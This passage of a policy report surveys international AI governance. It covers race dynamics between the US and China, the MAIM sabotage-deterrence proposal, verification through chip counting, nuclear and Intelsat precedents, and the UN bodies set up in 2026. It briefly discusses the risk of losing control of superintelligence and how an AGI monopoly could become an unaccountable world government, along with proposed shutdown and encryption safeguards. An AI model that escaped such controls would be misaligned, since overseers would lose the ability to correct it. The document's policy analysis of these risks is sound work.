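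Even a government that wants only security may race to build superintelligence if it distrusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build one.

Restraint may be easier if countries can respond to each other's choices over many years. Suppose racing costs 10, as in the first table. Until AGI arrives, each country also gains 2 a year if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 3 if it races alone. Each promises to hold back until the other races, and to race from then on. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, keeping the promise is worth 78 and breaking it 63 under Abraham and colleagues' equations. If the chance is 80%, keeping it is worth about 61 and breaking it about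 67. Restraint will therefore be easier to establish while AGI still seems far away. Each country must also be able to tell when the other breaks its promise.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models AI competition between the US and China. In the model, when the two countries choose only once, they sabotage each other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Repeated choices, powerful new weapons, and the option of striking first all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

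In each of the models, shared danger is the best basis for restraint, but the models cannot show how large the danger is, and governments may disagree about it. If American officials believe their engineers can control whatever they build, they will reason from the first table even if Chinese officials reason from the second, and both countries will race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They think that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, and that governments should turn this threat into a stable deterrent.

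In theory, a government that learned a rival was close to superintelligence would expect to end up at the mercy of the rival, or of the AI if the rival lost control. Because it could not rely on promises, it would threaten to disrupt the project, starting with secret interference in training and moving on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. The rival would expect to lose the project before benefiting from it, so it would avoid the most dangerous kinds of development or agree to inspections.

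One difficulty with MAIM is deciding when to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear signal to retaliate. Hendrycks suggests that the threshold should be fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help. But companies are automating research gradually. OpenAI, for example, has let its agents complete a growing share of research tasks on their own. A Chinese official would have to decide whether to act at 60%, 90% or some other share, probably without seeing the data.

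*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, adds that such a threshold may come too late, because the last steps to superintelligence could be very fast. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have those steps taking months to years. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

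This reply is convincing for deliberate attacks, since a government knows when it is about to disable another country's power grid. It is less convincing for AI research, where a company could cross the line while trying to build a better programming assistant. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja want them. But MIRI points out that this is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

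Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but it probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. In war games that MIRI describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither.

Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 200 if it succeeded. Even if sabotage had a 90% chance of ruining it, the project would be worth 20 on average, twice its cost, so a government would go ahead. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on its wider economy, and that would bring the two countries closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can be useful even if the project continues. A developer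 that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, and may choose safer methods if riskier ones are more likely to provoke an attack. These benefits are real, but they would only slow the race, which is less than MAIM's name suggests.

Protecting AI projects could further weaken the threat of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that leading data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that protecting AI projects would take much time and effort and make their developers less competitive. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres showed how vulnerable a few sites can be. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the US or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small sites.

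The most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, each side must stay ready to strike first based on uncertain evidence about the other's research. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that governments may think of sabotage anyway, but a government makes sabotage easier to carry out when it announces it as policy, prepares for it and asks its rival to leave its data centres exposed.

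Oscar Delaney of IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the chance that something like MAIM will happen at about 25%. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the US would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the figure does not cover how long such a peace would last. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China would carry out the sabotage and the US would refuse to back down, which could be very dangerous.

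### Protection, threats and reassurance

Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack on a country's AI projects: making the attack unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and giving the rival less reason to attack.

A government can protect data centres with air defences and better computer security, hide them, or build spare ones. These measures cost money immediately, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Private companies own most of America's AI industry and may not want to pay for spare capacity they hope never to use. Mueller also includes destroying the rival's weapons before it can use them, which would itself be an attack.

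*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a US policy of resilience. The US would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when nuclear rivalry became more stable partly because missile submarines could survive a first strike.

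The US could start Rideout without anyone's agreement, and most of the preparations would be useful in other emergencies. Rideout also addresses two motives for war. Stronger data centres make an attack on American AI less likely to succeed, and defences against AI-enabled weapons reduce what the US would lose if China got ahead. But neither reassures China about what the US might do with AGI. In the earlier bargaining example, B attacks because A is about to become stronger, and protecting A's laboratories would not change that. B might even attack sooner, before A had finished protecting them. Rideout also does little to stop a company from losing control of its own AI.

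Protecting AI projects from attack is hard to combine with MAIM, which requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that secretive, heavily protected projects would cause panic. Mueller thinks most protective measures should worry a rival less than new weapons would, because they add little to a country's ability to attack. This seems right for spare power lines and better computer security, but a secret underground data centre would look much more like preparation for a bid to dominate.

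The threat of retaliation works best against large attacks. China could not bomb dozens of American data centres anonymously, and doing so would risk nuclear war. The threat is weaker against sabotage that is hard to trace. Retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a country that is losing the race, which might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry if it could do similar damage to the leader's. Better methods of tracing attacks would help, and Mueller sees no drawback to them.

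Reassurance addresses the rival's reasons for attacking. Mazarr proposes that the US and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the US show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Unlike the option of holding back in the payoff tables, these measures would leave each country free to develop AI as fast as it liked. Mazarr also wants the US to gather better intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks by criminals and terrorists.

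This plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and will affect some fields long before others. If so, no single advance would give one side complete dominance, and a broken promise would do limited harm. If AI research sped up suddenly, the promises would be hardest to keep when they mattered most. Mazarr accepts that promises alone could not solve the problem, because the two countries trust each other too little.

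Rewards may be easier to believe than promises, especially if they continue only while the rival behaves well. For example, a country that received new medical AI models every year would risk losing them if it attacked the supplier, whereas a single large payment would give it no reason to behave well afterwards. But sharing technology can make a rival stronger, so the safest models to offer may be those that matter least to the balance of power.

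Mueller also recommends that whichever country is ahead avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. That country would lose nothing by doing so, but American AI companies attract investors with dramatic predictions, which Chinese military leaders can also read.

### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller, doubt that a traditional arms treaty could work for AI. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's armed forces or the rest of its economy. But AI is used throughout both, and the same system may plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. To check what it was doing, inspectors might need to see its code and data, which could reveal military and commercial secrets.

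One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. Rockets are the precedent. In the 1960s the US and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos and left space rockets above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Governments could likewise require military AI to run on special chips or separate networks, carry a digital mark, or keep records that explain its decisions.

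A small group of leading states and companies, which Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel", would set these rules. Members would supply military AI only to countries that followed them. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep their access to markets, much as timber firms seek environmental certificates because large retailers demand them.

An army could cheat by leaving the mark off its AI, so the cartel would have to inspect systems that appeared to be civilian, and the problem of secrets would return. Vaynman and Volpe recognise that members would be tempted to cheat. They say a cartel is possible only if cheating brings small and brief advantages, inspections do not expose important secrets, and the first country with AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. The cartel is therefore best suited to a world in which AGI is not decisive and the danger of a preventive war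 is already low.

An agreement among some countries to control AI could also preserve inequality between countries, because members would impose stricter rules on everyone else than on themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, kept India from buying sensitive technology until 2008. A similar arrangement for AI might reduce the risk of war between its members while making it harder for poorer countries to catch up.

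### Would it be safer if one side won quickly?

Some Americans think the safest course is for the United States to win the race to build advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give whoever has it complete dominance. If he is right and China cannot be trusted to hold back, a quick American victory might leave less time for a war and prevent an authoritarian government from dominating the world.

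Katzke and Futerman reply that the conditions for a safe victory contradict one another. China would have no reason to attack if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, but supporters of racing assume that it does. The US could try to hide the project, but the necessary data centres would be too large to conceal. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the US could lose.

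The US would also have to avoid losing control of the AI and prevent the people in charge of it from seizing power at home. Suppose it had an 80% chance of avoiding war, an 80% chance of keeping control if it did, and an 80% chance of then remaining a democracy. Its chance of doing all three would be only 51%. These odds are invented, and Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the real ones. Someone certain that China would race might still prefer such odds to losing the race.

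The case for a quick victory is therefore strongest if verification is impossible. If each country could see that the other was holding back, it would have much less reason to gamble on one. The US could also build a strong AI industry, leading in chips, medicine and ordinary business software, without racing for superintelligence to gain decisive power over China.

### What inspectors could see

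Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. For AI, the physical equipment is much easier to check than the research:

| What to check | How | What inspectors might miss |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Count them at the factory and record who buys them | Chips that somebody made or smuggled earlier |
| Data centres | Satellite images, cooling equipment and electricity use | Small sites, or computers inside other industrial buildings |
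| Large training runs | Inspections, auditors and records kept by the chips | Training spread over many sites or disguised as ordinary use |
| Progress in research | Whistleblowers, resident evaluators and spies | Methods that only a few people know |

Counting chips has a good precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and monitored what left it. Very few factories can make leading AI chips, so inspectors could monitor new production in a similar way. Older chips would be harder to count, especially those smuggled into China.

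Small errors in counting chips could matter a great deal. If a country owned the equivalent of five million H100 chips and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, the missing 100,000 would have more computing capacity than Huawei's data centre at Horinger. They would be difficult to hide in one place, because they would need roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 100,000 American homes. If they were spread over 50 sites, each site would need less than 3 megawatts, which many factories use. Training one model across those sites would be slower, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but such training may become easier.

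Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. Inspectors could use these records to check a developer's account of its training. The method requires chips that their owners cannot tamper with, and inspectors would still have to find the chips.

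Better algorithms also make a limit on compute less effective, because developers learn to do more with the same amount. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. An agreement would have to lower its limits regularly, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses.

Katzke and Futerman accept that governments could not control AI in general, for much the same reasons that Vaynman and Volpe give. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and because no hospital or bank would depend on a system that did not yet exist. Governments could protect military secrets by keeping the computers that train new models away from those their armed forces use. MIRI gives a reason to doubt that the distinction is so clear.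 New models improve at many things at once, so developers can make a model better at AI research without specifically trying to. A company might therefore approach superintelligence while developing its next commercial product.

MIRI prefers to set limits much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could observe these more easily, and governments would have longer to respond to a violation. Earlier limits would also delay some of AI's benefits, perhaps including new medicines.

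Verification does not have to be perfect. In the trust dilemma where racing lowers each country's payoff by 40, inspections would only need to make each side more than 50% confident that the other was holding back. They would need to be much better if one side hoped to gain by cheating. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of rivals restraining themselves because of a shared danger. But that treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building an enormous biological weapons programme.

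### What the US and China have discussed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons. An agreement to limit AI training or count chips would require far more from both governments than that statement did, because each would have to give up something it wants and let the other verify its compliance.

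The two governments still seemed a long way from this in 2026. Neither signed the declaration at that year's summit on military AI, and in August CNAS urged the US to open diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI. Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the US far behind China does not rule out an agreement that binds both equally. But equal limits would preserve America's large lead in compute, which China might not accept.

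Katzke and Futerman think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. Rival states may find it easiest to begin cooperating on a danger that neither wants to use against the other. Mazarr suggests they work together to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. Officials could warn each other about suspicious users and compare safeguards without revealing how fast their own AI is improving. This would give them some practice exchanging sensitive information before a crisis required it, though it would not limit the race.

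## Can one international arrangement serve both goals?

Any international arrangement for AI has to deal with conflicts between the two goals. A pact between the United States and China might keep the peace but leave most of the wealth from AI in those two countries. Giving every country the best AI might make the world more equal but would put dangerous tools in more hands.

### Where the goals conflict

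Central control of AI could reduce racing, because a single developer can stop for six months to test a system without falling behind anyone. But the people in charge might gain power over everybody else. How bad this would be depends partly on how much they control. A joint body could manage only the largest training runs and leave companies everywhere free to build and sell ordinary AI. How much central control reduces racing also depends on who joins. If the US and its allies merged their projects and China kept its own, there would be fewer competitors but still a race.

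Wide access spreads the gains from AI, but it also spreads the ability to make weapons. Suppose one person in ten million would use a sufficiently capable model to try to make a biological weapon. The 1.2 billion AI users that UNDP counts would include 120 such people. The ratio is invented, but the example shows why a company might hold back a model that nearly everyone would use harmlessly. The two goals conflict much less if developers can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones, for example by giving clinics help with diagnosis without giving anyone help with pathogens. The tension between the goals also concerns terrorism more than war between great powers. If two rivals gained a new ability at the same time, neither would suddenly become stronger than the other, so neither would have a new reason to start a preventive war.

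Export controls slow a rival, but they can also hold back poorer countries. The Biden administration's abandoned rule on chip exports placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most poor countries were not in that group. Few people saw these countries as military threats, but chips sold to them might have ended up in China. Narrower controls would harm poor countries less, but smugglers could evade them more easily.

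Controls may also provoke the rival. In 1941 the US cut off oil exports to Japan, which bought about four-fifths of its oil from America. Japan's leaders decided to fight before their reserves ran out, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December. China has more options than Japan had, because it makes some chips itself and its best models are not far behind America's. Controls seem most likely to lead to war if a rival expects them to weaken it permanently and sees no peaceful way around them.

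### The nuclear bargain

The usual proposal for reconciling the two goals is a bargain in which countries accept limits and inspections in exchange for access to the benefits of AI. Governments have tried to control nuclear technology this way since 1946.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a UN authority own all uranium mines and carry out all work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run nuclear power stations with fuel from the authority. The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough. It also wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed.

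Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it much harsher. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The plan would also have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, before the US gave up anything important. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. Only the US had any at the time. Each side was asking the other to give up its advantage first. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively vetoed it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

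Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would probably have failed for several reasons, including growing mistrust, and that by mid-1946 the US was negotiating only for propaganda. But they point out that officials had seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. People who had just lived through a world war were open to radical ideas, and Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger, whereas AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster.

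The next attempt was less ambitious. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The speech led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how IAEA inspectors account for a country's nuclear material and use seals and cameras to detect diversion.

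The bargain has limited the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. American alliances and pressure also helped. The bargain has done less for equality, because the treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to all other members, and those five have not disarmed.

It has also failed several times. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) lists as failures Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991, and North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. The paper adds that countries with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies from punishment.

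### How AI differs from uranium

AI is harder to govern than nuclear technology in most of the ways that Zaidi and Dafoe list. Private companies lead its development, it is already used worldwide, and its dangers are harder to understand. They also note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack. The US could therefore help another country build a power station without losing its own security. AI's strategic value has no such obvious limit, so a government may fear that any help it gives a rival will later put it at a disadvantage.

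The supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for sensitive nuclear goods, which would help inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) notes that only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield accepts that this helps inspectors only as long as the best AI needs enormous numbers of chips in one place.

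Access to AI may also be worth much more than access to nuclear power, which supplies about 9% of the world's electricity. That would give countries a stronger reason to accept the bargain, but it would also make expulsion crueller, because a country might lose the AI systems that run its hospitals over something its army did in secret.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. O'Keefe, who also led the work on the Windfall Clause, proposes that the US and its democratic allies start an agreement that most other countries could join. Members would make three commitments.

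Members of the agreement would regulate the most advanced AI within their borders. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud compute. The agreement would not cover models without such abilities. Members would also share the benefits of AI. Countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients could choose among cheap access to models, help with adapting them, compute to run them, training and cash. Members would keep dangerous AI from countries outside the agreement, mainly by controlling exports of chips, cloud compute and model weights (the trained parameters).

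The commitments support one another. Benefits compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and export controls stop non-members from using laxer rules to attract companies. A central organisation would set standards and each member would write them into its own laws, because O'Keefe does not think governments would let an international body regulate their companies directly. The organisation's experts and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. This is a serious threat because the US and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

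O'Keefe warns that a country might take the benefits and then leave with the chips and model weights. Suppose membership is worth 100 to a country, and it could gain 30 by secretly breaking the rules. If other members catch it, they expel it and withdraw whatever they can. The country does better by keeping the rules if

chance of getting caught × value it would lose > gain from cheating

The inspections then have to be this good:

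| What the country keeps after expulsion | Value it loses | Chance of getting caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all its benefits are online services | 100 | More than 30% |
| Half, in chips and downloaded models | 50 | More than 60% |
| Four-fifths | 20 | Even certainty is not enough |

The goals therefore conflict again within the bargain. Chips and downloaded models give a poorer country more independence, but they weaken its reason to follow the rules. Yearly cash payments, which the donors can stop, are a reasonable compromise.

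The same inequality shows why the bargain would work better for Kenya than for China. Benefits worth 100 could not restrain a government that hoped to gain 200 by reaching superintelligence first. A great power would also need some assurance that its rivals were holding back. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, but thinks the agreement would be seriously weakened without China if China learns to make its own advanced chips. Huawei still makes far less AI compute than Nvidia, so the threat of exclusion has some force for now.

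O'Keefe also says the plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. That assumption has weakened since 2024 because armed forces now use the most advanced models, which gives governments, as customers, a reason to regulate the companies leniently.

### Joint institutions compared

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a review that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions. The main designs differ in what they would leave in the hands of companies and individual states:

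| Design | Members | Votes | Who owns the AI | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency with a chip agreement | Any state that accepts the standards | One per state in the IAEA's general conference | Companies, as now | States that fail inspection cannot import advanced chips |
| Shared laboratory | States that help to pay for it | One per state at CERN | Members jointly | None over other laboratories |
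| Allied project | The US, its allies and companies | The US leads | Governments and companies | Control of chips and secure sites |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Nine founders, then other countries and companies | According to shares, with 52% for the US | The project | Exclusion from AI trade |

Belfield's proposed inspection agency would spread the benefits of AI and check that nobody misuses it, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. It could grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. A separate chip agreement would allow only countries that met its standards to import the most advanced chips. This arrangement would serve both goals and let companies keep competing. But the threat of losing chip imports would put little pressure on the US, whose companies design most of the chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists other common objections to the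 IAEA model, including the speed of AI development and the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement.

A shared laboratory modelled on CERN would give smaller countries a part in research they could not afford alone. CERN publishes its results. Doing the same with AI research would help poorer countries, but publishing a model that could design weapons would be reckless. CERN's budget is also less than $2 billion a year, too little to compete with the leading AI companies. A laboratory of this size would be better suited to safety research or medical models, and it would not stop others from racing to build advanced AI.

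Belfield also describes an allied project that would bring the largest training runs to secure sites under American leadership. He thinks this project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single company or state. But agreements with adversaries come in the last of the project's five phases, so China might spend years watching its rivals combine their strength.

### The satellite precedent

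William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a model from outside the nuclear field. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history of Intelsat, which the US and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it used the system. The US began with about 60% of the votes but needed allied support for important decisions. The founders reached agreement in two years, partly because they kept the group small and postponed the hardest questions. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

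Intelsat helped poorer countries more than the likely alternative would have. The telephone company AT&T had planned a network that needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted influence in the developing world, so it chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which worked with cheaper stations. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969. But it was never meant to restrain the Soviet Union, which set up a small rival system in 1971. Intelsat is therefore better evidence that allies can share a valuable technology than that rivals can agree not to fight over one.

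In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill bases a tentative plan on this history. The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join later. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The US would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", including non-members that agree not to train such models. Later members could buy the rest.

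Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the remaining 23% and the project left their shares out of the count, the US would have 52 of the other 77 votes, or 68%. That would meet the two-thirds vote requirement, so only the founders could stop the US. The draft treaty published with the plan leaves out the requirement for founders' support.

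The plan would guarantee poorer countries a share of the wealth, but the gap between them and richer countries would remain enormous. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year, countries in good standing would divide $100 billion of it, half equally and half according to population. Bangladesh would receive about $1.3 billion, or $8 per person. The US would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, though it would also have paid about half the costs.

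The effect on war is harder to predict. A project with a monopoly could slow down at dangerous moments, but to get far enough ahead, it would first pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If China stayed out, it would see a rival coalition speeding up, and it would lose all AI-related trade with the members unless it stopped training its own advanced models. The shares and promises offered to outsiders are meant to make this acceptable, but China would have the same reason to doubt them as B has to doubt A's promise in the bargaining example.

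### Could a single project become a tyranny?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a monopoly on AGI might give its owners control of the world. The board of the project that builds an AGI is the obvious candidate to decide whose instructions the AGI follows. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could disarm other countries and stop them from building their own. Its board would then be an unelected world government in practice. MacAskill and Hadshar think this depends on how fast AI improves and how long one project can stay ahead. It is less likely if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with AGI.

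One proposed safeguard is for democratic governments to run the project together, because each would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. In MacAskill's plan, the AI could not be loyal to one person or country. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, all founders would have access to switches that shut the centres down, and the project would encrypt its models and divide the pieces among the founders.

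The technical safeguards would help only if they could survive a determined attempt to remove them. Somebody has to decrypt a model to use it, so dividing the pieces protects a stored copy better than a running one. American troops could also seize the half of the computers on American soil. Allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, but this threat would weaken once the project had enough chips or could design new factories itself.

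The founders would also agree to renegotiate after a fixed period. The US accepted a smaller share of Intelsat, but it had expected its technological lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the US might be less willing to give up influence over AGI if its dominance were growing. Renegotiation would then depend on the goodwill of the US, which would have the most to lose.

People outside the founding countries would have little say. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people matters far more than extending representation to all eight billion. They also cite a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These are arguments against a worldwide vote on every decision, but they don't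 show how a garment worker in Dhaka would be protected if the coalition's interests conflicted with hers.

An inspection agency would avoid most of this danger, because several developers would remain and could check one another's power. It would also leave more of the race between developers in place. Which design is safer depends on whether a sudden leap to superintelligence is likely. If it is not, inspection seems the better choice, because a failed agency could be repaired, which might not be true of a failed monopoly.

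### What exists in late 2026

The UN has created two bodies on AI governance, a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue open to every government. Both address inequality between countries directly. But the General Assembly limited them to non-military AI, so they can help prevent war only indirectly, for instance by giving governments a shared understanding of the risks.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel warns that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot build, inspect or adapt. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) notes that the report also covers security and the economy. A full assessment is due in 2027. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects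 that spreading AI with the help of large technology companies could make poorer countries more dependent on those companies. Open-weight models would reduce that danger.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva a week after the report came out. In written submissions beforehand, governments' top priority was building skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). This suggests many governments would join an agreement mainly for the access it offered. The US and China attended but were reluctant to make commitments (Komaitis, *The Internet Had a North Star*, 2026). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among all 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026).

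The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Dialogue's chairs must also seek "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for AI governance. These understandings would feed into a UN review that September. They could help governments reach a bargain over access later, but they would not bind anyone.

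China supports a large role for the UN and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its proposals focus on sharing technology and skills, so they mainly address inequality between countries. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a mostly Chinese group of experts, calls for a framework centred on the UN and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. That criticism could be right even though China would benefit from an end to the controls. However, China has not offered to let inspectors into its own data centres.

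The US rejects central control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay voting against. Bloomberg reported in November that President Trump had told foreign leaders the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", although he also said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

The US makes agreements with chosen partners. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) presents this as a triumph of AI diplomacy. The example shows that access to American technology can bring unfriendly countries into the same group, but not that it would stop them from fighting. In July 2025 CNAS recommended a similar approach, in which the US would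 enforce export controls more strictly but help other countries use AI, so that they felt less need for advanced computing of their own. This might spread some of the gains and protect the American lead, but it would keep the partners dependent on the US.

Neither the US nor China has offered to limit its own most advanced AI in exchange for limits on the other's. Countries that supply both could press them to do so. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany also supply the chip industry with products that are hard to replace. MacAskill suggests that such countries form a coalition before negotiating with the US. They could ask for a share of the benefits for poorer countries as well as a say for themselves, but they would have to do so while the US still needed what they make.
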